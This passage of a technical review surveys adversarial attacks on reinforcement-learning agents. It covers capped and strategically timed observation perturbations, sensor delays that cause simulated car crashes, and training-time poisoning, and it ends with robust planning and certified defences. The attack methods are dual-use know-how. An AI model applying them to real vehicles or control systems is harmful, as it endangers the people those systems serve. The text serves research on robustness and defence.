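The planner needs someone to write a danger score for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the reward instead, but it became inaccurate over longer predictions. They trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames, and in the Atari games it predicted the contents of the console's memory, which are much simpler than the images. Δ also needs tuning, because the adversary attacks at minor opportunities when Δ is too low and finds few opportunities when it is too high.

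### Learning when to attack

Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead of a danger score. This policy, the antagonist, receives the negative of the victim's reward. At each step it outputs a number p and the action that an attack should make the victim take. It attacks if p is above 0.5 and it has attacks left. In principle it can learn to make an attack that lowers the victim's reward only later, because its training takes the whole episode into account.

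The antagonist in this design observes the state of the game but not the number of attacks it has left, although the best decision depends on both. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each cap from one to five attacks, which partly makes up for this. But an antagonist with a cap of five must still treat its first and last attacks the same way when the state is the same.

In Pong and Breakout the antagonist needed three attacks, one more than the planner needed. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the antagonist's lack of prior knowledge about the game. They also tested it on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The antagonist significantly reduced the reward with one attack on Hopper, a one-legged robot, two on an inverted pendulum, three on the two-legged Walker2d and five on HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs. Each step lasts about 4 milliseconds,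 so five attacks take about 20 milliseconds.

The order of these numbers may depend more on the rules of the tasks than on the policies. An episode of Hopper, Walker2d or the inverted pendulum ends when the robot or the pole falls, so one fall loses all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so a robot that stumbles can continue to collect reward.

### Can a few attacks do more damage than constant attack?

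A different approach is to fix the method of perturbing observations and learn only when to apply it. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to continuous control tasks. It proposes a theoretical framework for finding the best frames to attack and trains a frame-selection strategy against the victim. The paper reports that the resulting adversaries outperform one that attacks every frame.

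A limited attack can't do more damage than the best every-step attack, because an every-step adversary can copy any limited one. If a limited attack does more damage in a comparison, the every-step attack it was compared with was not the best possible.

A companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021), explains how this can happen. It analyses untargeted attacks, which push the victim away from its preferred action without choosing what it should do instead. In one example, a grid has one end state worth +1 and another worth −1. The best and worst routes pass through the same square and both leave it to the right, so going right there is the best move for both the victim and the adversary. An attack that must change the victim's preferred action in every square will interfere with this move, so it can't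 be the most damaging attack.

This attack is stronger when it can skip frames. An attacker that chooses its frames can still choose all of them, so with a fixed perturbation method the best selection always does at least as much damage as constant attack. It is therefore unsurprising that a well-trained selector does better. The comparison shows that the untargeted attack sometimes helps the victim, but it is not evidence that restricting an adversary makes it more dangerous.

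The companion paper also proves that good timing can't fully compensate for an untargeted attack. In a second grid, such an attack pushes the victim off the best route but never onto the worst one, whatever moments the adversary chooses. The paper's own attack therefore first trains a policy to minimize reward in the environment, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates this policy.

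### Recent attacks on driving policies

Much recent work on learned timing concerns simulated driving, where the adversary tries to cause a collision. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) studied a car turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. The adversary observes the car, the traffic around it, and the action the victim would take without an attack. Unlike Sun and colleagues' antagonist, it also observes how many attacks it has left.

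Fan and colleagues also changed the adversary's reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The victim's reward is its speed minus a penalty for collisions, so an adversary trained to minimise that reward might just make the car drive slowly. During training, they end each episode once the adversary has used its last attack, because the later steps contain no decisions for it to learn from.

The experiments covered four victims in episodes of at most 30 steps. Three used the standard algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3, and the fourth used FNI-RL, which is designed for safe driving. The adversary caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, using 2 to 3.5 attacks on average. FNI-RL did no better than the rest. It crashed in 2% of episodes without attacks and in 89% or 94% with them, depending on how the adversary computed its perturbations.

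Raising the cap from five attacks to ten increased the collision rate for this driver from 86% to 94%, but the adversary still used only about three attacks on average. Fan and colleagues also let an adversary replace the victim's action directly, so that every attack had its intended effect. This adversary used 1.6 to 3.9 attacks on average, so more precise control wouldn't have reduced the number much. Causing a crash in this scenario seems to take roughly two or three well-chosen wrong actions.

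An adversary that attacked at every step achieved a higher collision rate in six of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. It used 17 to 23 attacks, fewer than 30 because a collision ends the episode. In one comparison, against the SAC driver, it caused collisions in only 79% of episodes with about 23 attacks, while the limited adversary reached 98% with 3.4. As with the frame-selection result, this shows that the every-step adversary was trained badly.

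*Less is More* reports that its limited attack is at least 130% more efficient than constant attack. Efficiency is the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05 × number of attacks), so each additional attack lowers the score even if the collision rate stays the same. Against the PPO driver, constant attack caused collisions in 98% of episodes with 17.4 attacks, and the limited attack in 96% with 2.5. The limited attack therefore scored about twice as high (0.85 against 0.41) despite causing slightly fewer collisions.

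*Sharpening the Spear* (2025), from the same group, addresses a weakness in this method. An adversary with very few attacks rarely causes a collision by chance, so it has little to learn from at first. The paper starts with a record of successful attacks and trains an "expert" policy to imitate them. Training then penalizes the adversary for departing from the expert's decisions, and the penalty shrinks as the adversary's own results improve.

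This adversary was limited to four attacks with an ε of 0.05, and used about three on average. It caused collisions in 56% to 83% of episodes when tested against PPO, SAC and TD3 drivers on a left turn and a motorway slip road. Without attacks, the drivers crashed in at most 2% of episodes.

The measured danger also depends heavily on how the adversary is trained. On the left turn, an adversary trained without the expert made the TD3 driver crash in 39% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. With the expert, the rate was 81% and barely varied between runs. Testing with only the first adversary would have understated the driver's crash rate by about half. On the slip road, however, training with the expert reduced the collision rate for the same type of driver from 66% to 56%.

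The more recent *STA* delays a sensor's reading instead of altering it. The driving policies receive a camera image together with numerical data such as speed and planned route, and an attack replaces one of the two with its value from ten steps earlier. Both inputs are still genuine readings, but they no longer describe the same moment. The adversary observes the victim's intended action and its own remaining budget, and chooses when to attack and which input to delay. A collision within a set number of steps after an attack counts as a success, so the adversary can learn from effects that take time to appear.

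In dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator, the adversary made a PPO driver collide in 35.6% of episodes with an average of 24.2 attacks. The strongest baseline, a learned adversary that perturbs the observations, reached 16.8% with 29.4 attacks. When the same delays hit a random input at random moments, the driver collided in 4.0% of episodes, compared with 6.8% without any attack. The random and chosen attacks used the same kind of interference, so the difference must come from the adversary's choices, although the test doesn't separate the choice of moment from the choice of input.

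The advantage was smaller against a SAC driver, at 18.2% compared with 16.8%. Against DARRL, a driver trained to withstand perturbed observations, the delays did worse than the baseline, at 18.6% compared with 32.2%. The delays had their largest effect on a driving policy based on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. This policy crashed in 62% of episodes, with 27 attacks on average, while the other attacks caused collisions in at most 2%.

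The adversary attacked often, interfering with about half of the steps or more, under a cap of 30 attacks in episodes of at most 50 steps. *STA* shows that an adversary can learn to use a budget well, but it doesn't test how few delays would be enough.

### What the numbers of attacks mean

| Attack | Victims | Number of attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate (Kos and Song) | Pong | About 120 per episode | Far more damage than 125 evenly spaced attacks |
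| Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | Five Atari games | 25% of steps on average | Same damage as attacking at every step |
| Entropy (Qu and colleagues) | Breakout, DQN | 6 per episode | Score falls from 224 to 13.7 |
| Planner (Sun and colleagues) | Pong, Breakout | 2 per ball | Player misses the ball |
| Planner (Sun and colleagues) | TORCS | 1 per episode | Usually a crash or loss of control |
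| Antagonist (Sun and colleagues) | Pong, Breakout | 3 per life | Player loses the life |
| Antagonist (Sun and colleagues) | Four MuJoCo tasks | 1 to 5 per episode | Large loss of reward |
| Learned, budget-aware (Fan and colleagues) | Left turn | 2.0 to 3.4 per episode | Collisions in 88–98% of episodes |
| Learned, with expert (*Sharpening the Spear*) | Left turn, slip road | 2.7 to 3.1 per episode | Collisions in 56–83% of episodes |
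| Learned delays (*STA*) | Town driving, PPO, SAC and DARRL | 24 to 26 per episode | Collisions in 18–36% of episodes |

The table's two attack counts for Pong are in different units. Kos and Song's 120 attacks are for a whole episode, and Sun and colleagues' two are for a single ball. A Pong episode lasts until one side has 21 points, so an adversary that needs two attacks per point needs at least 42 to make the victim lose every point. If the victim lost 21 points in a row, 120 attacks would be just under six per point, so the improvement is closer to threefold than to the sixtyfold difference in the table. Sun and colleagues measured about the same number of attacks per point for the preference gap.

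Attack rates are also hard to compare because episodes differ in length. Successful attacks often shorten the episode, as Qu and colleagues observed in all six of their games, so the same number of attacks makes up a larger share of the steps. Three attacks are about 10% of the steps in a 30-step left turn, but less than 1% of the steps in a 400-step TORCS episode.

In many of these tasks, a single serious mistake also ends the episode or makes the agent lose a life. For example, a crash ends the drive, and a fall ends an episode of Hopper. The smallest attack counts come mainly from such tasks, where the adversary needs to find only one moment when a mistake would have that effect. They aren't evidence that one or two attacks would do lasting damage in a task where the victim can recover.

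The counts also leave out the adversary's preparation. The single attack in TORCS relied on a prediction model trained on millions of frames. The antagonists for the MuJoCo robots trained for 8 million frames against their victims, and the adversary in *STA* for 800,000 steps. Most of the attacks on observations also used the gradients of the victim's network. Fan and colleagues describe their attack as black-box because the adversary sees only the victim's observations and actions, but they compute the perturbations with two methods that normally require gradients. Qu and colleagues avoided gradients but needed many queries per frame. An adversary with less access to the victim might need more attacks, or might not succeed.

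Nearly all the victim policies had no defence against perturbed observations, and some weren't very good at their task. The PPO and TD3 driving policies in *Less is More* were trained for only 12,000 steps, and they crashed in 10% and 20% of episodes without an attack.

Each count is an upper limit on the number of attacks the best adversary would need against the victims tested. A better planner or a longer training run could lower the count, as happened in Pong. A low count is therefore good evidence that a policy is vulnerable, but a high count or a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is robust.

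Lin, Sun, Fan and their colleagues all argue that an adversary that attacks less often is harder to detect. This is plausible, but none of them tested a detector, so we don't know whether three large errors in a 30-step drive would be less noticeable than small perturbations throughout.

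## What if the adversary cannot choose its moments freely?

An adversary with a capped number of attacks can still choose when to use them, as the planner in TORCS could by waiting for the corner. Many real adversaries would have less choice. Someone who interferes with a car's camera from the roadside can do so only while the car is passing, and a faulty data link may corrupt frames at regular intervals, wherever the car is. How much these limits on timing help the victim depends largely on whether it can recover once the interference stops.

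### One short window

Krish and Rahmati (2025) argue in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacks on scattered critical moments are often unrealistic because the attacker must be able to manipulate the agent at arbitrary times. They add that computing perturbations that do enough damage in short bursts often takes too long to be practical. Their threat model lets the attacker act only for a small number of consecutive steps. On simulated MuJoCo robots, their attack, SequΛ, drastically reduced performance within brief windows and was as effective as attacks on non-consecutive steps. They also found situations in which attacks at sporadic key moments failed to do enough damage.

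A window makes the timing problem much smaller. In an episode of 1,000 steps there are about 8 trillion ways to place five attacks, but only 996 places to put a window of five. The adversary makes a single timing decision, when to open the window, so the recursion for an ideal adversary becomes

W_t(s) = min { E[r_t + γ W_{t+1}(s′)], S_t(s) },

where W_t(s) is the lowest expected return while the window is still unused, and S_t(s) is the lowest expected return if it opens now.

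The best attack in a single window can't do more damage than the best scattered attack on the same number of steps, so Krish and Rahmati's result has two possible explanations. Either the freedom to scatter attacks adds little damage on these robots, or the comparison didn't use the best scattered attacks.

The first explanation is plausible for machines with momentum. A simulated robot takes a new action every few milliseconds, so one wrong command barely moves it, and the next clean observation lets the policy correct the error. Several wrong commands in a row add up. In the extreme case of the robot on the narrow bridge, two consecutive attacks make it fall, while two attacks separated by a clean step do nothing. The trained jammer in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* also settled on a single block for the pendulum and the pole, though not for the quadrotor.

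Pong should give a different result. To make the victim lose every point, the adversary has to spread its 42 or more attacks over 21 balls, and a single window of 42 steps would cover a few balls at most. Restricting the adversary to one window greatly weakens it when the damage comes from many separate mistakes, though it has little effect when one failure ends the episode.

Consecutive attacks may also need less computation, because the adversary can exploit the similarity between successive states, as Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) do in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This matters on a physical robot, where the adversary has to produce each perturbation before the next frame arrives.

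The adversary still has to decide when to open the window. If failure is irreversible, a good time is shortly before the victim would be at risk of failing anyway. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses a rule like this and attacks when the victim's value estimate falls below a threshold, for example when a running robot is about to fall. Kos and Song did the opposite in Pong and attacked when the estimate was high. Both rules make sense for their tasks, because a Pong player has most to lose when it is about to win a point, and a small disturbance is enough to make an unsteady robot fall. But a low estimate can also mean that the victim has already failed and has little left to lose.

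### A fixed schedule

With a fixed schedule, such as Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame of Pong, the adversary can't wait for a vulnerable moment. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues attacked every second, fourth or sixth frame, and also tried attacking only the first half or only the second half of the episode.

The victims were four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and use it to train their policies. The timing tests used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. Episodes in these tasks have a fixed length, so a robot that falls loses reward but can get up and continue.

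The table shows the results for two of the agents, averaged over five attacks that target different parts of the network. The score is the average return for perturbation sizes between 0 and 0.12, scaled so that 1 is perfect. Because the average includes the return without an attack, an attack that removed all the reward at every non-zero size tested would still leave a score of about 0.16.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
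|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The damage falls much faster than the number of attacks. R2-Dreamer scored 0.96 when random noise, which does little harm, replaced the attack on every sixth frame, so 0.96 is a rough estimate of its score without attacks. Compared with that, attacking every frame lowered the score by about 0.45, every second frame by about 0.22, and every fourth frame by about 0.03. If each attack did a fixed amount of damage, attacking every fourth frame would have lowered it by about 0.11. The agent recovers almost fully when it gets three clean frames between attacks, but one is too few.

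The schedule in *ARB4WM* guarantees the victim three clean frames after each attack. An adversary with the same number of attacks could place them all in one block and deny the victim those clean frames, so the result does not show that these agents can safely tolerate every attack on a quarter of their frames. Lin and colleagues also attacked about 25% of steps, on different agents and games, but their adversary chose which steps to attack and did as much damage as an attack on every step.

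When the adversary attacked half the frames, targeting the first half of the episode did more damage than targeting every second frame, and targeting the second half did less. With one of the five attacks, for example, all four agents scored lower when it covered the first half (0.69 to 0.76) than when it hit every second frame (0.76 to 0.80). This suggests that attacking consecutive frames isn't more damaging in itself, and that the position of the block in the episode matters.

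### Does memory carry a disturbance forward?

Zhang and colleagues attribute these patterns to memory. A Dreamer agent acts on a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step from their previous values, its last action and the new image. A false image leaves an error in this state, which can affect decisions after the attack has stopped.

They describe the effect with a linear approximation. An attack at step k changes the recurrent state, and each later step j multiplies that change by a matrix A_j, which measures how strongly the state at step j depends on the state at step j − 1. The total change in the agent's output at step t is the sum of the remaining effects of all attacks up to that step.

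A simplified version replaces each matrix with a single number ρ between 0 and 1 and assumes that every attack pushes in the same direction. If the adversary attacks every n-th step for long enough, the disturbance just after an attack approaches

1 + ρ^n + ρ^(2n) + … = 1/(1 − ρ^n)

times the effect of one attack. With ρ = 0.8, the peak is 5.0 times the effect of one attack when every step is attacked, 2.8 times for every second step, 1.7 for every fourth and 1.4 for every sixth. The average disturbance over time, however, is simply proportional to the number of attacks. If damage depended only on this average, attacking every fourth frame would do half as much as attacking every second one. The much smaller loss in the experiment suggests that the agents can correct disturbances up to a certain size and lose reward mainly when the peak exceeds it.

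The stronger effect of early attacks is less clear evidence of memory. An attack in the first half can reduce the reward in both halves, while an attack in the second half can reduce it only in that half. Also, a robot lying on the ground when the attack stops has to get up even if its memory is correct, so an agent with no memory could show the same pattern.

One of the five attacks tries to push the recurrent state as far as possible from its correct value. If corrupted memory were the main source of lasting damage, we might expect this attack to do especially well when it stops halfway. In that test it left R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.72, while an attack on the agent's value estimate left it with 0.68. Corrupted memory could still have an effect, since all five attacks alter the recurrent state to some extent and a large change isn't necessarily a harmful one. A more direct test would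 restore the correct recurrent state when the attack stops, leave the robot where it is, and measure how much of the later loss disappears.

Some agents have a more explicit memory called a reward machine, a small set of states that records how much of a task the agent has completed. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests what happens when an attacker falsifies the events that update it. In one test, the agents still avoided failure about 30% of the time, and the paper suggests that better timing could leave the victim less chance to recover. In one environment, the attacker had to falsify about 60% of the events to make one group of agents fail 20% of the time.

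The harm can also come well after the attack. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues predict an agent's future actions by watching its behaviour, without access to its network, and warn that attackers could use devices controlled by such agents as "time bombs". Measuring performance only during the attack would miss this damage.

### Attacks during training

An attack during training can have a longer-lasting effect because it changes the policy's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained agents to protect a critical server in a simulated network of 32 computers while an intruder spread from three of them. At each step, the agent could isolate a computer, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. The attacker falsified the status of two computers, reporting a clean one as compromised and a compromised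 one as clean.

Without attacks, the two agents learned to save 21 and 20 computers. An attacker who could poison every step and falsify any computers reduced these numbers to 3.3 and 4.9 on average. Han and colleagues then limited the attacker to poisoning the first three steps of each training episode and restricted which computers it could falsify. The time limit weakened the attack in every scenario, but the attack remained effective.

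Limiting the attacker to three steps per episode restricts it less in training than in use, because it gets three more steps in each new episode and the agent learns from all of them. In this task, the first three steps also include most of the important decisions, since each agent learned to defend by isolating four computers one after another.

An agent can also recover from attacks during training. In another experiment, Han and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward in up to 5% of the agent's experiences, choosing those that would most increase its training error. The false rewards delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the agent still found the best actions, presumably because the correct rewards in its other experiences outweighed them.

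### A bound for an attack of K steps

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the damage from a short attack. They consider a team of agents that must keep its safety cost, a discounted total of penalties for unsafe behaviour, below a set level. The adversary perturbs the observations of m agents by up to ε during the first K steps and then stops. The increase in the expected safety cost is at most

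2 m² ε L c (p + γ/(1 − γ)) × (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ).

The terms before the multiplication sign limit the damage from one attacked step. A perturbation of size ε changes each agent's action probabilities by at most Lε, so m agents together change them by at most mLε. Changing one agent's action can raise the expected present and future cost by at most c(p + γ/(1 − γ)), where c limits a single agent's influence and p is the highest probability that any joint action leads to an unsafe state at the next step. With m agents, this limit on the cost increase is also multiplied by m.

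By the clean-advantage identity, only the attacked steps contribute, and the last factor is the sum of their discounted weights, as in the capped version of Russo and Proutiere's bound. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 1 for one step, about 4.9 for five, 39.5 for 50 and 100 for an endless attack. The result is tighter than Zhu and colleagues' separate bound for endless attacks, which has an extra term for how an attack changes the states the team visits.

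A five-step attack therefore has a factor about 20 times smaller than an endless one, but this factor reflects only the number of attacked steps and their discounting. The other part of the bound covers the possible damage from each step. It contains γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, because one wrong action can change the cost at every later step.

The same arithmetic applies to the return. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100. If a wrong action reduces the reward by 1 and the agent recovers immediately, five attacks at the start reduce the return by 4.9. If the first wrong action instead destroys the agent after it has collected that step's reward, one attack reduces the return by 99, although the factor for one attack is only 1. For this second agent, the bound on five attacks is about 4.9 × 99 = 485, nearly five times the return it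 could lose.

The bound also can't show whether consecutive attacks are more or less dangerous than scattered ones. Discounting gives the first K steps the largest weights, so a bound that covers those steps holds for any K attacked steps. The bound assumes the worst possible state at every attacked step, so it doesn't account for whether the victim would have recovered between attacks.

Discounting can also make a late attack look harmless. If a five-step window opens at step 200 instead of at the start, its factor falls from 4.9 to about 0.66, but a crash at step 200 damages a car just as badly as an earlier one. Unsafe behaviour also doesn't always show up in the return. When Zhu and colleagues attacked three of six agents controlling a simulated robot hand, the safety cost of one team rose from 7.2 to 26.3 while its reward stayed almost the same, at 634.9 compared with 632.9.

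## What can be guaranteed when the number of attacks is capped?

A guarantee is a proof that no adversary within the threat model can reduce performance below a stated limit. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better adversary might still succeed. The bounds of Russo and Proutiere and of Zhu and colleagues are guarantees for policies that do not take the cap into account. A victim that knows the cap can plan for it, and may be able to guarantee better performance than a victim that prepares for an attack at every step.

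### Planning for at most D departures

Mannor, Mebel and Xu studied this problem in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), five years before the first attacks on neural-network policies, though they were concerned with model errors rather than attackers. Someone who plans with a Markov decision process usually has only estimates of its rewards and transition probabilities, called the nominal values. A robust Markov decision process adds an uncertainty set for each state, made up of other values that might apply there, and the planner seeks the policy with the best return under the worst of these values. Earlier work let every state take its worst values at once, which rarely happens in practice and leads to overcautious policies. Mannor and colleagues kept the uncertainty sets but allowed at most D departures from the nominal values.

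In the adaptive version of their model, the victim plays against an opponent called Nature. At each step the victim chooses an action. Nature sees the action and either leaves the nominal values in place or uses one departure to substitute others from the uncertainty set. The victim then learns which of the two happened. Let G_t(s, d) be the highest expected return that the victim can guarantee from step t onwards, in state s with d departures left. Then

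G_t(s, d) = max over a of min { normal, departure }

normal = r(s, a) + E[G_{t+1}(s′, d)], under the nominal values

departure = min over the uncertainty set of r(s, a) + E[G_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)]

When d = 0, only the normal option remains. This recursion adds a maximum over the victim's actions to the attacker's recursion. Mannor and colleagues prove that the resulting strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

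The running time of the calculation is of the order of

T × D × |S| × |A| × (|S| + M),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and M is the work needed to find the worst values in one uncertainty set. Planning for a cap therefore takes about D times as long as planning for a departure at every step.

An adversary that replaces the victim's action fits this model, because the uncertainty set can include the reward and transition probabilities of the substituted action. The model doesn't cover attacks on observations, because it requires the victim to know the true state. McMahan and colleagues' hardness result suggests that no equally simple recursion exists for observation attacks, although the proof doesn't cover small caps on the number of attacks.

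### A two-step example

Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips and chooses a fast or a safe route for each. An adversary can attack once, after seeing which route the robot has chosen. An attack has no effect on the safe route.

| | Fast | Fast, if attacked | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Trip 2 | 14 | −30 | 9 |

If the adversary has already used its attack before trip 2, the robot should take the fast route on that trip and earn 14. Otherwise it should take the safe route and earn 9. On trip 1, the fast route leads to a total of 4 + 14 = 18 if the adversary attacks and 10 + 9 = 19 if it waits. The safe route guarantees only 5 + 9 = 14, so the robot should start with the fast route, which guarantees 18.

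A robot that always takes the safe route is guaranteed 14, and one that always takes the fast route can end up with −20. The recursion gives these policies for D = 2 and D = 0, respectively. The policy for D = 1 does better because it risks an attack on trip 1, where an attack loses the robot only 6 and makes the fast route safe on trip 2.

The guarantee of 18 holds only if the adversary cannot exceed the cap. Against an adversary with two attacks, the same policy takes the fast route twice and ends up with 4 − 30 = −26.

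### What the victim has to see

The robot can guarantee 18 only if it knows whether the adversary has used its attack. If it can't tell, it has to choose both routes in advance. This assumes that the robot doesn't see its reward for trip 1 either, since a reward of 4 would reveal the attack. Fast then safe guarantees 13, and safe then fast guarantees −25. The best choice is to take the safe route twice, which guarantees 14. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an adversary that attacks trip 1 with probability 0.85 and trip 2 otherwise can keep the average total reward of every plan at 14 or less.

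A robot that wrongly believes the attack is over is worse off than one with no information, because it takes the fast route on trip 2 and can end up with −20. An adversary that could fake the signs of an attack would therefore have a reason to do so.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the adaptive model as a game played on D + 1 copies of the state space. Each departure moves play to the next copy, and in the last copy only the nominal values apply. The victim may need to act differently on two visits to the same state, but it only has to remember the number of past departures. Grand-Clément stresses that seeing this number is a significant change from ordinary robust planning, in which the victim sees only states and its own actions. The victim usually can't tell from the next state which probabilities produced it, unless the nominal values rule that state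 out.

According to Mannor and colleagues, the victim can recognise a departure from the nominal values if there is an external signal, such as a storm for a helicopter pilot or a market crash for an investor. It can also recognise a departure that produces an event that is very rare under the nominal values. In that case, the victim can count every such event as a departure and plan for one or two extra departures to cover false alarms. A slightly altered image gives neither kind of sign, so the adaptive guarantee suits open interference better than hidden attacks.

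Mannor and colleagues also study a non-adaptive version, in which Nature chooses up to D states in advance and their values depart for the whole episode. The victim never learns which states Nature chose. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if each uncertainty set is just a line segment. If only the rewards can depart, finding the best policy takes polynomial time.

Planning is harder when Nature commits in advance than when it adapts, even though committing leaves it less freedom. The planner can solve the adaptive version one step at a time, but when Nature commits in advance, the most damaging set of states depends on the whole policy, so the problem no longer splits into steps.

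The non-adaptive guarantee can be lower than the adaptive one. In the delivery example it is 14, compared with 18 in the adaptive version, because the robot gains more from seeing the attack than Nature gains from choosing when to attack.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the adaptive model to k-rectangular sets. As Grand-Clément explains, a set of possible departures is k-rectangular if, whatever has happened so far, the remaining possibilities form one of at most k sets. Ordinary robust planning has k = 1 because past departures don't restrict later ones. A cap of D departures has k = D + 1, one for each number of departures that could be left. The planner adds a label for the remaining possibilities to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. A similar label would handle an attack window by recording whether the window has opened and how many steps of it are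 left.

The generalisation still requires the victim to observe every departure, and k can be very large for some sets. Grand-Clément also notes that it is unclear how to extend the idea to tasks with no fixed end. For the original cap, Mannor and colleagues also solve tasks with no fixed end, using discounting. They also allow partial departures, which use up the budget in proportion to their size.

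### Choosing the cap

The planner still needs a value for D. Mannor and colleagues give a rule for departures that occur independently of each other. Let A be the expected number of departures in the episode, which is the sum of their probabilities at each step. Then with probability at least 1 − q, the actual number is no more than

A + (1/3) ln(1/q) × [1 + √(1 + 18A / ln(1/q))].

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a departure has a 2% chance of occurring at each. Then A = 2, and for 99% confidence (q = 0.01) the formula gives a cap of about 8.1. A policy planned for eight departures therefore covers at least 99% of episodes. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, since an exact calculation gives six, but it also works when the probability varies from step to step. The cap grows more slowly than the episode length. With 1,000 steps at the same rate, the cap is about 35,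 or 3.5% of the steps instead of 8%.

The required cap depends heavily on whether departures are independent across steps. If a fault instead occurs in 2% of episodes and lasts from the first step to the last, each step still has a 2% chance of a departure. But 2% of episodes now contain 100 departures, so no cap below 100 gives 99% confidence.

An adversary that chooses when to strike doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its attacks depend on the state, its earlier attacks and its goal, and so have no fixed probability at each step. Even if it attacked twice in each of the last ten episodes, the theorem doesn't rule out 20 attacks in the next. A cap on its attacks has to come from a limit on its resources or access, such as the charge in a jammer's battery.

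For random faults, the recursion is cautious in a different way, because it assumes that they will come at the worst possible moments. Mannor and colleagues tested it on random faults in a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items, which it buys for 5 each and sells for 50. The number of customers on a normal day is random and averages 10, but 20 arrive on a "rush" day. Storing n items costs 2n², and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². A shop with 10 items in stock pays 200 for storage and another 700 in penalties if there is a rush. With 20 items it can serve everyone, but it pays 800 for storage.

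Mannor and colleagues planned policies for different values of D and tested them at three rush probabilities, using 100,000 simulated runs. With a suitable D, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as the best policy for a known rush probability. The policies for D = 0 and D = 100 both did worse. With D = 0, the shop plans for no rushes and runs short of stock when one comes. With D = 100, it plans for a rush every day and pays for storage it seldom needs.

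The shop can recognise most rushes from the number of customers. Only about 0.35% of normal days have 20 or more customers, which is roughly one day in every three runs of 100 days.

The rushes came at random, so the simulation measures average earnings under faults and doesn't test the guarantee. Setting D to the expected number of rushes also requires some knowledge of how likely they are. A planner who knew the exact probability could put it into an ordinary model and wouldn't need a cap.

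### Guarantees under other limits

The recursion needs a full model of the environment and a victim that sees both the true state and past attacks. Other guarantees drop some of these requirements but limit the adversary differently. Kumar and colleagues certify the return of a policy whose observations an adversary can alter. De Persis and Tesi (2015) prove in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* that a machine remains stable when a jammer repeatedly cuts it off from its controller.

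| | Mannor and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | De Persis and Tesi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | Rewards and transitions | Observations | Whether messages arrive |
| Limit | D departures per episode | Total perturbation size B per episode | Average frequency and duration of jamming |
| What the defender needs | Full model, true state, count of past departures | Random noise on every observation, many test episodes | Linear model, stabilising controller |
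| What is guaranteed | Expected return | Probability of a result, or expected return | Stability |

### Certifying a return by adding noise

In Kumar and colleagues' method, policy smoothing, the victim adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in training and in use. A perturbation that is small compared with the noise then has little effect on the distribution of what the policy receives. Suppose the victim achieves some result, such as winning a round of Pong, with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Against any adversary with a total perturbation size of B, it still does so with probability at least

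Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 when B equals σ, 0.63 when B is twice σ and 0.25 when B is three times σ. For a return that can take many values, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to the probability of exceeding each value and combine the results into a bound on the expected return. They estimate the probabilities without attack from 10,000 episodes, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

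The adversary may adapt each perturbation to everything that has happened so far. This makes the proof harder than for an image classifier, because the victim's actions reveal something about the noise it has added, and the adversary can use that to choose later perturbations. Kumar and colleagues prove that, even so, the worst case is an adversary that uses its whole budget on the first observation. The bound is tight, and they construct a one-step game in which an adversary achieves it exactly. The proof needs no model of the environment and no assumptions about the policy's network.

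The certificate also covers a capped number of attacks, because D attacks of size ε, measured in the ℓ2 norm over the whole observation, fit within a total budget of ε√D. Quadrupling the number of attacks therefore weakens the guarantee only as much as doubling the size of each attack.

For images, the choice of norm makes a large difference. The Pong images in these experiments have 84 × 84 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.01 has an ℓ2 size of 0.84, and ten such attacks have a combined ℓ2 size of about 2.7. For B to equal σ, the noise on each pixel would need a standard deviation of 2.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and no policy could play from such an image. The certificate is useful for much smaller perturbations, or for tasks with few inputs, such as Cartpole, where the policy observes only four numbers to balance a pole on a cart.

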